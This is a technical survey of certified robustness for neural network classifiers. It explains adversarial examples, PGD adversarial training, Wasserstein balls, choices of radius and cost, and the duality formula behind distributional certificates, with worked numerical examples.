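# Certified Robustness of Neural Networks through Optimal Transport and Wasserstein Training

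## Certificates, attacks and the distance between distributions

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a proven limit on how badly the network can perform when its inputs, or the distribution they come from, change by a bounded amount. Certificates based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass as efficiently as possible, measure the size of that change by how far the data have to move. Wasserstein training uses the same measure while the network is learning, to make the limit low enough to be useful.

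### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$, say the pixel values of an image, and computes one score per class. These scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. To train the network one needs a loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which turns the logits into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label $y$:

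$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the average loss over a set of examples is small.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that trained networks classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They always found such a change, usually too slight for a person to notice, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise is far less harmful. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left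 it at 51%, even though the noise made the digits hardly readable.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear score $w^\top x$ with $n$ input features to explain why such small changes matter. Shifting every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, $m = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no pixel changes by more than 0.1, yet the score rises by 7.84. For a network, they replaced $w$ with the gradient of the loss and took one step, $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$, which they called the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. Training a network of the same kind on such examples reduced the error rate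 to 17.9%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole contest as one problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. They approximated the inner maximum by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

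$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\Pi$ clips each pixel back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The final $x^t$ then replaces the original input in an ordinary training update. Repeated over the whole training set, this is standard adversarial training. The resulting networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST against the strongest attacks in the authors' tests, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

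### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The inner maximization problem has many local maxima, and each run of PGD climbs toward only one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached local maxima with nearly equal loss. This is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the worst case, though they conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. A failed PGD attack therefore doesn't prove that no harmful change to the image exists, because the search may have missed one.

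Attacks often miss adversarial examples that exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference. Seven made gradients missing, random or numerically useless, which stalled gradient-based attacks. With attacks designed to get around this, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. PGD training was not broken and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. They also noted that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while a defender has to rule out every attack.

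The cycle of defence and attack was still going eight years later. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied a defence that gives each real class a "dummy" twin. Training steers adversarial examples towards the twin of their true class, and at test time the twin is converted back to the correct label. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for testing robustness, only pushes an image out of its true class, so the image often lands in the twin and is still classified correctly. The defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.61% under AutoAttack, but fell to 29.52% under an attack that pushed images away from both classes at once.

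A certificate approaches the same unknown number from the other side. An attack exhibits one harmful change, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the worst case. A certificate is a proof about every change within the budget, so it gives an upper bound:

$$\text{loss under attack} \;\le\; \text{true worst-case loss} \;\le\; \text{certified bound}$$

For accuracy the order reverses, because high accuracy is good and high loss is bad. Suppose that out of 100 test images a proof covers 60 and an attack succeeds on 25, counting any that the network misclassified from the start. Robust accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct even under the worst allowed change, then lies between 60% and 75%, because the other 15 images could go either way. The ordering also helps to check the mathematics and the code. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit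 Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy at several budgets, and accuracy under AutoAttack is higher each time, as it has to be if the certificates are correct.

Either side can cause the gap. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, distinguishes complete verification, which determines whether each image is safe, from incomplete verification, which may fail to certify a safe image. Complete verification is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case, so most practical certificates are incomplete.

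A certificate also guarantees less than the word suggests. For a single input, it is often a certified radius, a distance within which the predicted class provably does not change. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified defences, points out that this guarantee holds around whatever input the model receives, including one that an attacker has already altered, so a correct proof can protect a wrong label.

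### Moving one distribution onto another

So far we have bounded the change to each input separately, by $\varepsilon$. Optimal transport lets us bound the change to a whole dataset at once.

The ground cost $c(x, x')$ is the price of moving a data point from $x$ to $x'$, for example the squared Euclidean distance. A coupling of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is a plan for turning one into the other: a joint distribution $\pi$ over pairs $(x, x')$ that tells how much probability goes from each $x$ to each $x'$, with total departures matching $P$ and total arrivals matching $Q$. Write $\Pi(P,Q)$ for the set of all couplings and $d$ for the distance between points. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is the cost of the cheapest plan when the price is $d^p$, with a $p$-th root at the end to return to units of distance:

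$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\inf_{\pi \in \Pi(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[d(x,x')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

For example, suppose $P$ puts half its probability at 0 and half at 3 on a line, and $Q$ puts half at 1 and half at 5. One plan sends 0 to 1 and 3 to 5, and another sends 0 to 5 and 3 to 1.

| Plan | Distances moved | Average distance | Average squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
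| 0 to 1, 3 to 5 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0 to 5, 3 to 1 | 5 and 2 | 3.5 | 14.5 | 5 |

Every other coupling is a blend of these two, with a cost between theirs, so the uncrossed plan is optimal. Hence $W_1 = 1.5$ and $W_2 = \sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$. As $p$ grows, the longest move counts for more, and in the limit only that move matters. $W_\infty$ is therefore the smallest achievable maximum movement, which here is 2. $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ increases.

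Both plans in the table are transport maps, which are couplings that send each starting point to a single destination. Some couplings are not maps. If all of $P$ sits at 0 and $Q$ is split between $-1$ and 1, the mass at 0 has to be split, which no map can do. For classifiers, researchers usually set the cost of changing a label to infinity, so an adversary can alter the image of a cat but cannot relabel it as a dog.

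### Wasserstein balls and what they contain

The Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $P$ is the set of all distributions $Q$ with $W_p(P,Q) \le \varepsilon$. The worst-case loss is the largest expected loss over that set:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

$P$ is often the empirical distribution, which puts equal weight on each point of a sample. Some papers use squared distance as the ground cost and omit the final square root, so the same ball has budget $\varepsilon^2$ in their results.

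For $p = \infty$, the worst-case average loss over the Wasserstein ball is exactly the quantity inside the min-max problem of adversarial training, provided that both use the same distance between inputs. The two are linked because $W_\infty(P,Q) \le \varepsilon$ holds exactly when some coupling moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$ (Pydi and Jog, 2022, *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*). For any such $Q$, the loss at each destination is at most the largest loss within $\varepsilon$ of where that mass started, so the average loss under $Q$ cannot exceed the pointwise worst case. Conversely, moving every input to its own worst point within $\varepsilon$ gives a distribution inside the ball whose average loss equals the pointwise worst case. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. For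 more general losses, one must check that the expectation is well defined.

A finite $p$ gives the adversary more freedom. Moving every input by at most $\varepsilon$ keeps the average of $d^p$ at or below $\varepsilon^p$, so the adversary can still do everything a pointwise adversary can. Staib and Jegelka used this fact in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* to prove that the worst-case loss is at least as large as under a pointwise attack. The adversary can also move some inputs further than $\varepsilon$ by moving others less. Suppose four correctly classified inputs lie at distances 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3 from the nearest point with a wrong label, and $\varepsilon = 1$. A pointwise adversary flips the two nearest, and accuracy falls to 50%. Under $W_2$, the squared distances moved can total at most 4. Flipping the three nearest inputs uses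 $0.25 + 0.25 + 1.44 = 1.94$. The remaining 2.06 is enough to move about 23% of the weight on the last input, since moving all of it would take 9. Accuracy falls to about 19%. Splitting a point like this matters little in a large sample, where one point carries hardly any weight.

So a distributional certificate with finite $p$ is a stronger guarantee at the same $\varepsilon$, and harder to get. It applies only to an average and guarantees nothing about any particular image.

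Another common way to define a ball around a distribution uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$, which is infinite whenever $Q$ puts weight where $P$ has none. Around an empirical distribution, such a ball contains only the original sample points with new weights. Brightening one photograph by a single level makes the divergence infinite, while the Wasserstein distance from the original distribution stays small. Reweighting is a sensible model when the mix of familiar cases may shift, but it does not cover adversarial examples, which are new points. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) finds no strong theoretical link between divergence balls and adversarial training.

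The simplest certificate for a Wasserstein ball uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input:

$$L = \sup_{x \ne x'} \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{d(x,x')}$$

Suppose the loss, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant $L$. Along any coupling the loss rises by at most $L$ times the distance moved, so the expected loss under every $Q$ in the ball is at most the original expected loss plus $L\varepsilon$. For example, an average loss of 0.2 with $L = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives a proved upper bound of 0.5. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, note that computing $L$ exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, and that loose upper bounds on it reach the order of a million for AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. With $L = 10^6$, the certificate still holds but is too loose to be useful.

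### How the subject began

Two papers from 2017, written in parallel, brought Wasserstein balls to deep networks. Staib and Jegelka compared the distributional adversary with pointwise attacks and gave an algorithm that learns a separate movement budget for each training example. As they raised $p$ from 2 to 7 on MNIST, the learned budgets clustered around the common value of 0.1, as the theory predicts. Although the distributional adversary is stronger, ordinary iterated adversarial training still had the lowest error against pointwise attacks. They suggested that their algorithms may not have reached the optimum, or that training against the distributional adversary trades some pointwise robustness for distributional robustness.

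*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) also provides a certificate. It replaces the hard limit on movement with a penalty proportional to transport cost, which by a duality formula splits the search over distributions into a separate search for each data point. If the loss is smooth and the penalty high enough, each search has a single maximum that gradient ascent can find, so the worst case is computable and the bound is valid. Athalye and colleagues left the method out of their attacks because it came with a proof. However, the guarantee covers only small to moderate changes, and at larger budgets the method becomes a heuristic like the others. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues still regard this as the central difficulty, because a penalty high enough to make the search easy also keeps the adversary close to the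 original data.

Getting from these definitions to a guarantee for a network takes several steps. The first is to choose the ground cost and the budget, which determine the changes the guarantee covers. The next is to train the network, either against an adversary penalized for moving the data or with a constraint that keeps its output from changing faster than its input. The certificate can come from this training, from the slope of a trained network, or from adding random noise to the network's inputs. A bound computed on a sample must also hold for unseen data, and attacks are needed to show how loose it is. All of these steps take computing time, which can determine whether anyone carries them out for large models.

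## Choosing which changes the guarantee covers

A distributional certificate always guarantees that the average loss is at most $B$ for every distribution within a radius $\varepsilon$ of some reference distribution. The changes it covers depend on the reference distribution, the norm that measures movement, the order $p$, the treatment of labels and the size of $\varepsilon$, so two certificates with the same $\varepsilon$ and $B$ can cover very different changes.

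### The reference distribution

The simplest choice is to centre the ball on the test set. The average loss on those particular 10,000 images is then guaranteed to stay below $B$, however someone alters them within the budget. This guarantee needs no statistical argument, because the duality formula behind the bound holds around any distribution.

A more ambitious choice is to centre the guarantee on the population, the unknown distribution that the data come from. The guarantee then extends to images that nobody has collected yet, but it holds only with high probability over the draw of the sample, and it includes an extra error term. Sinha and colleagues prove a bound of this kind from training data. They concede that the error term may be too large for security-critical use, and for such cases they offer the version centred on the test set.

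### The norm inside the ground cost

The two usual norms are $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any one pixel value, and $\ell_2$, the Euclidean distance. An $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the adversary change every pixel a little, while an $\ell_2$ budget allows either large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

For CIFAR-10 images, a guarantee at 8/255, a common $\ell_\infty$ budget, does not imply one at 0.5, the usual $\ell_2$ budget, or vice versa. Each image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and changing all of them by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, which exceeds the $\ell_2$ budget. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) equates the $\ell_2$ budget roughly with changing a third of the values by 4/255. But that budget also allows a single value to change by 0.5, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget does not.

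Sinha and colleagues train with squared Euclidean cost. They argue that in most situations it is reasonable to defend against an adversary who concentrates on the influential features, rather than one who may alter every feature at once. They note that the cost can be set to infinity outside a chosen region of the image. The guarantee then covers any change within the budget, but only in that region.

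The norm also affects which features a robust classifier can use. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the best robust classifier for two equally common Gaussian classes centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, one feature of $\mu$ equals 1, and a hundred others equal 0.1. With no adversary, the best classifier errs on 7.9% of inputs. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary with budget 0.1 can cancel all hundred weak features and cut the strong one to 0.9, which raises the lowest possible error to 18.4%. An $\ell_2$ adversary with the same budget raises it to 9.4%. The same classifier is best at every $\ell_2$ budget, because the noise and the $\ell_2$ ball are both the same in every direction. The best classifier does change with the $\ell_\infty$ budget, so robustness to that adversary lowers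 accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

### The order p

At equal $\varepsilon$, the worst-case loss is largest for $p = 1$ and smallest for $p = \infty$, because $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ grows. For any coupling and any $p \le q$,

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[d^p]\big)^{1/p} \le \big(\mathbb{E}[d^q]\big)^{1/q}$$

Apply this to the best coupling for order $q$, and it follows that $W_p \le W_q$. Every distribution in the $W_q$ ball therefore also lies in the $W_p$ ball, and a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller:

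$$\sup_{W_1(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\ge\; \sup_{W_2(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\ge\; \sup_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$$

Take again the four correctly classified inputs at distances 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3 from the nearest wrong label, with $\varepsilon = 1$:

| Order $p$ | What the budget limits | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | average distance | 10% |
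| 2 | root of the average squared distance | 19% |
| 10 | close to the largest distance | 34% |
| $\infty$ | largest distance | 50% |

The choice of $p$ affects how far a single image can move. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.5$ in Euclidean distance. With $p = \infty$, no image can move further than 0.5. With $p = 2$, one image in a hundred can move 5 if the rest stay unchanged. With $p = 1$, that image can move 50, which lets the adversary replace it with almost any other image, since an all-black CIFAR-10 image is only 55.4 from an all-white one.

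For an attacker who tampers with one input at a time, $p = \infty$ is the natural choice because it is the only order that limits how far each input can move. However, Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, point out that $W_\infty$ does not minimise an average cost, so the classical duality theorem does not apply. A finite $p$ suits a drift in the data, where most inputs change slightly and a few change a lot. The curvature of the squared cost ($p = 2$) also makes the worst case easier to find.

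A proof for $p = 1$ covers every other order at the same $\varepsilon$. The Lipschitz bound, original loss plus $L\varepsilon$, holds for $p = 1$, so it gives the same number for every $p$. When the real threat is pointwise, this bound can be looser than necessary because it also covers long moves that the attacker cannot make.

A small $p$ can also make the worst-case loss infinite, which leaves no finite certificate. *Capture, Propagate, and Control Distributional Uncertainty* (Aolaritei, Lanzetti and Dörfler, 2023), a paper on control theory, shows how probability mass can move arbitrarily far away while the distribution stays inside a Wasserstein ball. Under $W_2$, moving a fraction $\varepsilon^2/n^2$ of the data out to distance $n$ uses $\varepsilon^2$ of the transport budget, whatever $n$ is. If the loss at distance $n$ grows like $n^3$, this adds about $\varepsilon^2 n$ to the average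 loss, which therefore grows without limit as $n$ increases. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) shows that for a linear predictor with loss $|y - \theta^\top x|^\alpha$ and fixed labels, the worst-case loss is infinite whenever $p < \alpha$, however small the budget. Squared error therefore has no finite certificate at $p = 1$. This problem does not arise for images, because pixel values are bounded.

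### Whether labels may move

The transport cost of changing a label is usually set to infinity, which suits a test-time attacker who controls the input but not its true label. The guarantee then covers only changes to images.

Giving label changes infinite cost also fixes the share of each class, because no probability can move from one label to another. Data from a hospital where tumours are twice as common as in the reference data therefore lies outside every ball, even if the scans look exactly the same. Pydi and Jog give each class its own ball of radius $\varepsilon$, which also stops the adversary from using the whole budget on one class.

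Chu also allows label changes to have a finite transport cost. If changing one label has a transport cost of 10, with $p = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the adversary can relabel at most 1% of the data. The average loss is then guaranteed to stay below $B$ even if images change slightly and up to 1% of labels are wrong, as long as the total transport cost is at most $\varepsilon$. This guarantee suits noisy labels or a changing mix of classes, but it is a poor model of an attacker who changes only the input.

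Fixed labels cause a different problem when images can move far. If the adversary turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the certificate still treats "cat" as the correct label, so a network that outputs "dog" incurs a loss. Pydi and Jog contrast this definition of risk with one that uses the true label of the altered input. A perfect classifier has zero risk at any budget under the alternative, but may not under the usual definition. The usual definition is reasonable when the budget is too small to change what a picture shows, but with finite $p$, a small average budget doesn't ensure that every picture still shows the same thing.

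### Reading the radius in the right units

Some papers report a squared budget, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary Wasserstein radius. Sinha and colleagues write $\rho$ for the limit on average squared distance, and they set $\varepsilon^2 = \rho$ when they compare their method with pointwise training. Aolaritei and colleagues also use squared cost, but they call the squared budget $\varepsilon$. A "radius of 0.25" in such a paper allows a root-mean-square movement of 0.5, so a reader who takes it for an ordinary radius will underestimate the radius by half. For budgets above 1, the reader will overestimate it, since a squared budget of 4 is a radius of only 2.

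Rescaling the data can cause the same mistake, because it multiplies an ordinary radius by the scaling factor but a squared budget by the square of that factor. Going from pixel values between 0 and 1 to values between 0 and 255 multiplies a Euclidean radius by 255 and a squared budget by 65,025. Two radii are comparable only if they use the same cost and data scale, and the final root is taken for both or for neither.

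### Distance between datasets and distance between two images

"Wasserstein robustness" can also refer to robustness against changes within a single image. In that sense, the distance between two images is the least average distance that light must travel, from pixel to pixel, to turn one into the other. The budget then limits how far light moves within a picture, whereas in a Wasserstein ball around a dataset it limits how far whole pictures move through the space of possible pictures.

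For example, shifting a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide on a black background, one column to the right changes 40 pixels completely. The Euclidean distance is 6.3 and the $\ell_\infty$ distance is 1, both far beyond the customary budgets, but the light has moved by only one pixel. Halving the stroke's brightness instead gives a Euclidean distance of 2.2, but the pixel-mass distance is zero once both images are scaled to the same total light.

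A pixel-mass certificate therefore covers slight shifts and distortions of a single image. Researchers have built such certificates by adding random noise. A certificate for a ball around the dataset, with Euclidean ground cost, covers changes that are small in Euclidean distance. One could combine the two by using pixel-mass distance as the ground cost between images, but "Wasserstein" in a paper's title usually refers to one or the other.

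### Where the radius comes from

The most common argument for a radius is that people should not notice the change. On CIFAR-10 the choice is now conventional. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, uses 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. Bai and colleagues adopt both numbers without citing any experiment on what people can see. They also use them for $p = 2$, where the argument is weaker because a few changes can be obvious even when the average change is too small to notice. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5 is a clear upper limit, because the adversary can then turn every image into the same uniform grey and no classifier can do better than guess.

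The radius can also be set by measuring a shift in the data. For example, the Wasserstein distance between a sample of scans from one hospital and a sample from another can serve as $\varepsilon$. A certificate around the first hospital's data then covers the second hospital's sample, provided that the class proportions match or the distance between points with different labels is finite. This is probably the most meaningful way to choose a radius for changing conditions. Sinha and colleagues name adaptation to new domains as a natural application, but their MNIST experiments fix the penalty on movement and compute the resulting radius. One obstacle to measuring the shift is that, when the data have thousands of dimensions, even two samples from the same source are far apart, so the measured distance mixes real shift with sampling noise.

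The remaining source is sampling error, which calls for a ball around the empirical distribution large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. Aolaritei and colleagues construct such a ball for the random disturbances acting on a controlled system. From $n$ recorded disturbances with $r$ components each, they take a squared-cost radius of order $n^{-1/\max\{2,r\}}$. With two components, a hundred times more data shrinks that radius tenfold. For images, $r$ is so large that the radius barely shrinks as the sample grows.

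The choices of $p$ and label cost also have to fit this aim. If $p = \infty$ and the data has unbounded range, no Wasserstein ball of finite radius around a sample contains the true distribution. The same is true if the label cost is infinite and the sample's class proportions differ from the true ones, as they nearly always do when the sample is random.

### The limit that the data set

However we choose the radius, the data may make good performance impossible. Suppose a cat image and a dog image lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. The adversary can move both to the midpoint, changing each by at most $\varepsilon$. A classifier has to give that point one label, so it gets at most one of the two right. This holds for any network, training method and amount of computing time.

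The largest number of such pairs that share no image gives a lower bound on the error rate. For example, in a set of four cats and four dogs, suppose cat A lies within $2\varepsilon$ of dogs 1 and 2, cat B lies within $2\varepsilon$ of dog 2, and no other cat and dog are that close. Of these three close pairs, at most two can be chosen without reusing an image, namely A with 1 and B with 2. The classifier must fail on at least one image in each, so its error rate is at least 2 out of 8, or 25%. A classifier that fails only on cats A and B achieves exactly this rate.

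Bhagoji and colleagues, and Pydi and Jog with a simpler proof, show that this counting argument is exact for two equally likely classes $P_0$ and $P_1$. The least error that any classifier can reach against a pointwise adversary is

$$R^*_\varepsilon = \tfrac12\big(1 - D_\varepsilon\big), \qquad D_\varepsilon = \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(P_0,P_1)} \Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[d(x,x') > 2\varepsilon\big]$$

$D_\varepsilon$ is an optimal transport cost, but here the mass moves from one class to the other. Moving a unit of mass costs 0 up to a distance of $2\varepsilon$ and 1 beyond it. In the example, the best plan moves two of the four cats at no cost, so $D_\varepsilon = 1/2$ and $R^*_\varepsilon = 1/4$. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula gives the lowest possible error without an adversary. $R^*_\varepsilon$ reaches 1/2, the error of a coin toss, exactly when the $W_\infty$ distance between the classes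 is at most $2\varepsilon$.

For an adversary with finite $p$, the limit can be even higher. Suppose one class is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, all of the other is at 0, and $\varepsilon = 1/4$. A pointwise adversary can make the half of the first class below 1/2 meet the second class, so the least error is 1/4. An adversary with $p = 1$ can squeeze the first class into the lower half of the interval and spread the second class over the same half, moving each class by 1/4 on average. The classes then coincide, so the least error is 1/2. Pydi and Jog use these two distributions with $\varepsilon = 3/4$ and report a pointwise error of 3/8, but their own formula gives 1/2.

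On real data the calculation is a matching problem. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, computed all distances between the classes, and found the largest set of pairs that lie within $2\varepsilon$ and share no image. For $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error stays at zero until $\varepsilon$ is about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. Pydi and Jog also found zero error up to 40/255 for cats and dogs. Both results are for two classes, and both papers leave open an exact formula for more classes.

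A limit of zero on a sample is weak evidence about the population, because a few thousand images cover very little of the space of possible images. Pydi and Jog therefore also replaced each image with a Gaussian cloud around it. For CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, the limit is zero for the images and at least 25% for the clouds. The 25% figure comes from very wide clouds, with a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of the two classes, so the true limit for natural photographs remains unknown. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives further limits from the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

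Existing networks are much less robust than the samples allow. In the $\ell_2$ experiments of Bhagoji and colleagues, adversarial training stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST and only 1.5 on CIFAR-10, even though the CIFAR-10 classes are further apart and leave more room for a robust classifier. They measured the networks' loss with PGD, which can only understate it, so the real gap is at least as wide as reported. At the usual budgets, overlap between the sampled classes doesn't explain the errors, and better training could still remove many of them.

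## Training with a penalty on movement and computing the certificate

Searching a Wasserstein ball directly for its worst distribution is intractable for a neural network because the ball contains infinitely many distributions. The duality formula mentioned earlier reduces the problem to one search per data point and one search over a single number, the adversary's penalty $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost.

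### Replacing the budget with a price

Keep the network's weights fixed for now and write $\ell(x)$ for the loss at a data point $x$, with its label held fixed. Let $\rho$ be the budget, the limit on average transport cost. With squared distance as the ground cost, $\rho = \varepsilon^2$. If the adversary pays $\lambda$ per unit of cost and has no other limit, the most it can gain from $x$ is the penalised loss

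$$\varphi_\lambda(x) = \sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(x') - \lambda\, c(x,x')\big\}$$

This is never below $\ell(x)$, because staying put costs nothing. Write $W_c(P,Q)$ for the least average cost of turning $P$ into $Q$. The dual formula is then

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\lambda]\Big\}$$

Half of this is easy to prove, and it is the half that certificates need: every $\lambda$, good or bad, gives a valid upper bound. Take any $Q$ in the ball and a coupling of $P$ and $Q$ with average cost at most $\rho$. By the definition of $\varphi_\lambda$, every pair $(x,x')$ in the coupling satisfies

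$$\ell(x') \le \varphi_\lambda(x) + \lambda\, c(x,x')$$

Averaging over the coupling turns the left side into $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$, because the destinations follow $Q$. The first term on the right becomes $\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\lambda]$, because the starting points follow $P$, and the second is at most $\lambda\rho$. So $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\lambda]$ for every $Q$ in the ball. The bound requires no assumptions about the network, and $\lambda$ does not have to be optimal.

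### A worked example

Suppose the input $z$ is one-dimensional, with loss $z^2/2$ and transport cost $(z-z_0)^2$, and the sample has two points, 0 and 3. The average loss on the sample is $(0+4.5)/2 = 2.25$.

With $\lambda = 2$, an adversary starting from $z_0$ maximises $z^2/2 - 2(z-z_0)^2$. The derivative, $z - 4(z-z_0)$, is zero at $z = 4z_0/3$, so the adversarial map keeps 0 fixed and sends 3 to 4. The penalised losses are 0 and $8-2=6$, and their average is 3.

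The average cost of these moves is $(0+1)/2 = 0.5$, so the bound at a budget of 0.5 is $2\times 0.5 + 3 = 4$. The moved sample, with points at 0 and 4, lies inside the ball and has an average loss of $(0+8)/2 = 4$. No valid bound can be lower than that, so the certificate is exact.

At a budget of 2, the same $\lambda$ gives $2\times 2+3 = 7$, which is valid but too high. For a general $\lambda$ above 1/2 the penalised loss works out to $\lambda z_0^2/(2\lambda-1)$, so the bound at budget 2 is

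$$2\lambda + \frac{4.5\,\lambda}{2\lambda-1}$$

This is smallest at $\lambda = 1.25$, where the bound is 6.25. At this $\lambda$ the adversary moves the point at 3 to 5, which uses the whole budget of 2. The moved sample has an average loss of $12.5/2 = 6.25$, so the bound is again exact.

| Budget $\rho$ | Bound with $\lambda=2$ | True worst-case loss | Best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
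| 1 | 5 | 4.87 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 7 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 4.5 | 12 | 9 | 1 |

A price that suits one budget still does fairly well at nearby budgets, but the bound gets looser as the budget moves away.

### Why the best price gives the exact answer

The other half of the formula is the claim that some $\lambda$ leaves no gap. The shortest proof, in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022), uses the worst-case loss as a function of the budget, $V(\rho)$.

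$V$ is concave, meaning that each extra unit of budget adds no more loss than the unit before it. If two distributions have transport costs $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, an equal mixture has a transport cost of at most the average of $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, and its expected loss is the average of theirs. So $V$ at the midpoint of $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ is at least the average of $V(\rho_1)$ and $V(\rho_2)$.

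A concave curve is the lower edge of all the straight lines that lie on or above it. For a given slope $\lambda$, the lowest such line for $V$ crosses the vertical axis at the maximum of $V(\rho)-\lambda\rho$ over $\rho$. This is the most the adversary can gain when each unit of movement is penalized by $\lambda$ and there is no limit on total movement. Without that limit, the adversary can choose the best destination for each data point separately, so the maximum equals $\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\lambda]$. The line's height at $\rho$ is therefore $\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\lambda]$, and minimizing this height over $\lambda$ gives $V(\rho)$.

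The best $\lambda$ is the slope of $V$, so if it is 1.25 at a budget of 2, a small increase in the budget raises the worst-case loss by 1.25 times that increase.

The formula is exact under two technical conditions. First, if $P$ is continuous, the destinations chosen separately for each point must together form a function that can be averaged. Zhang and colleagues show that the formula holds at every positive budget exactly when this is possible. This is not an issue for a finite sample, where Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that it is enough to pick one maximiser per data point. Second, the budget must be above zero. Suppose the loss is 0 at $z=0$ and 1 everywhere else, and all the data sit at 0. With no movement the loss is 0, but the formula gives 1, because however heavily movement is penalised, an arbitrarily small move raises the loss to 1 and incurs almost no penalty. The formula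 still gives a valid bound in this case, but not a tight one.

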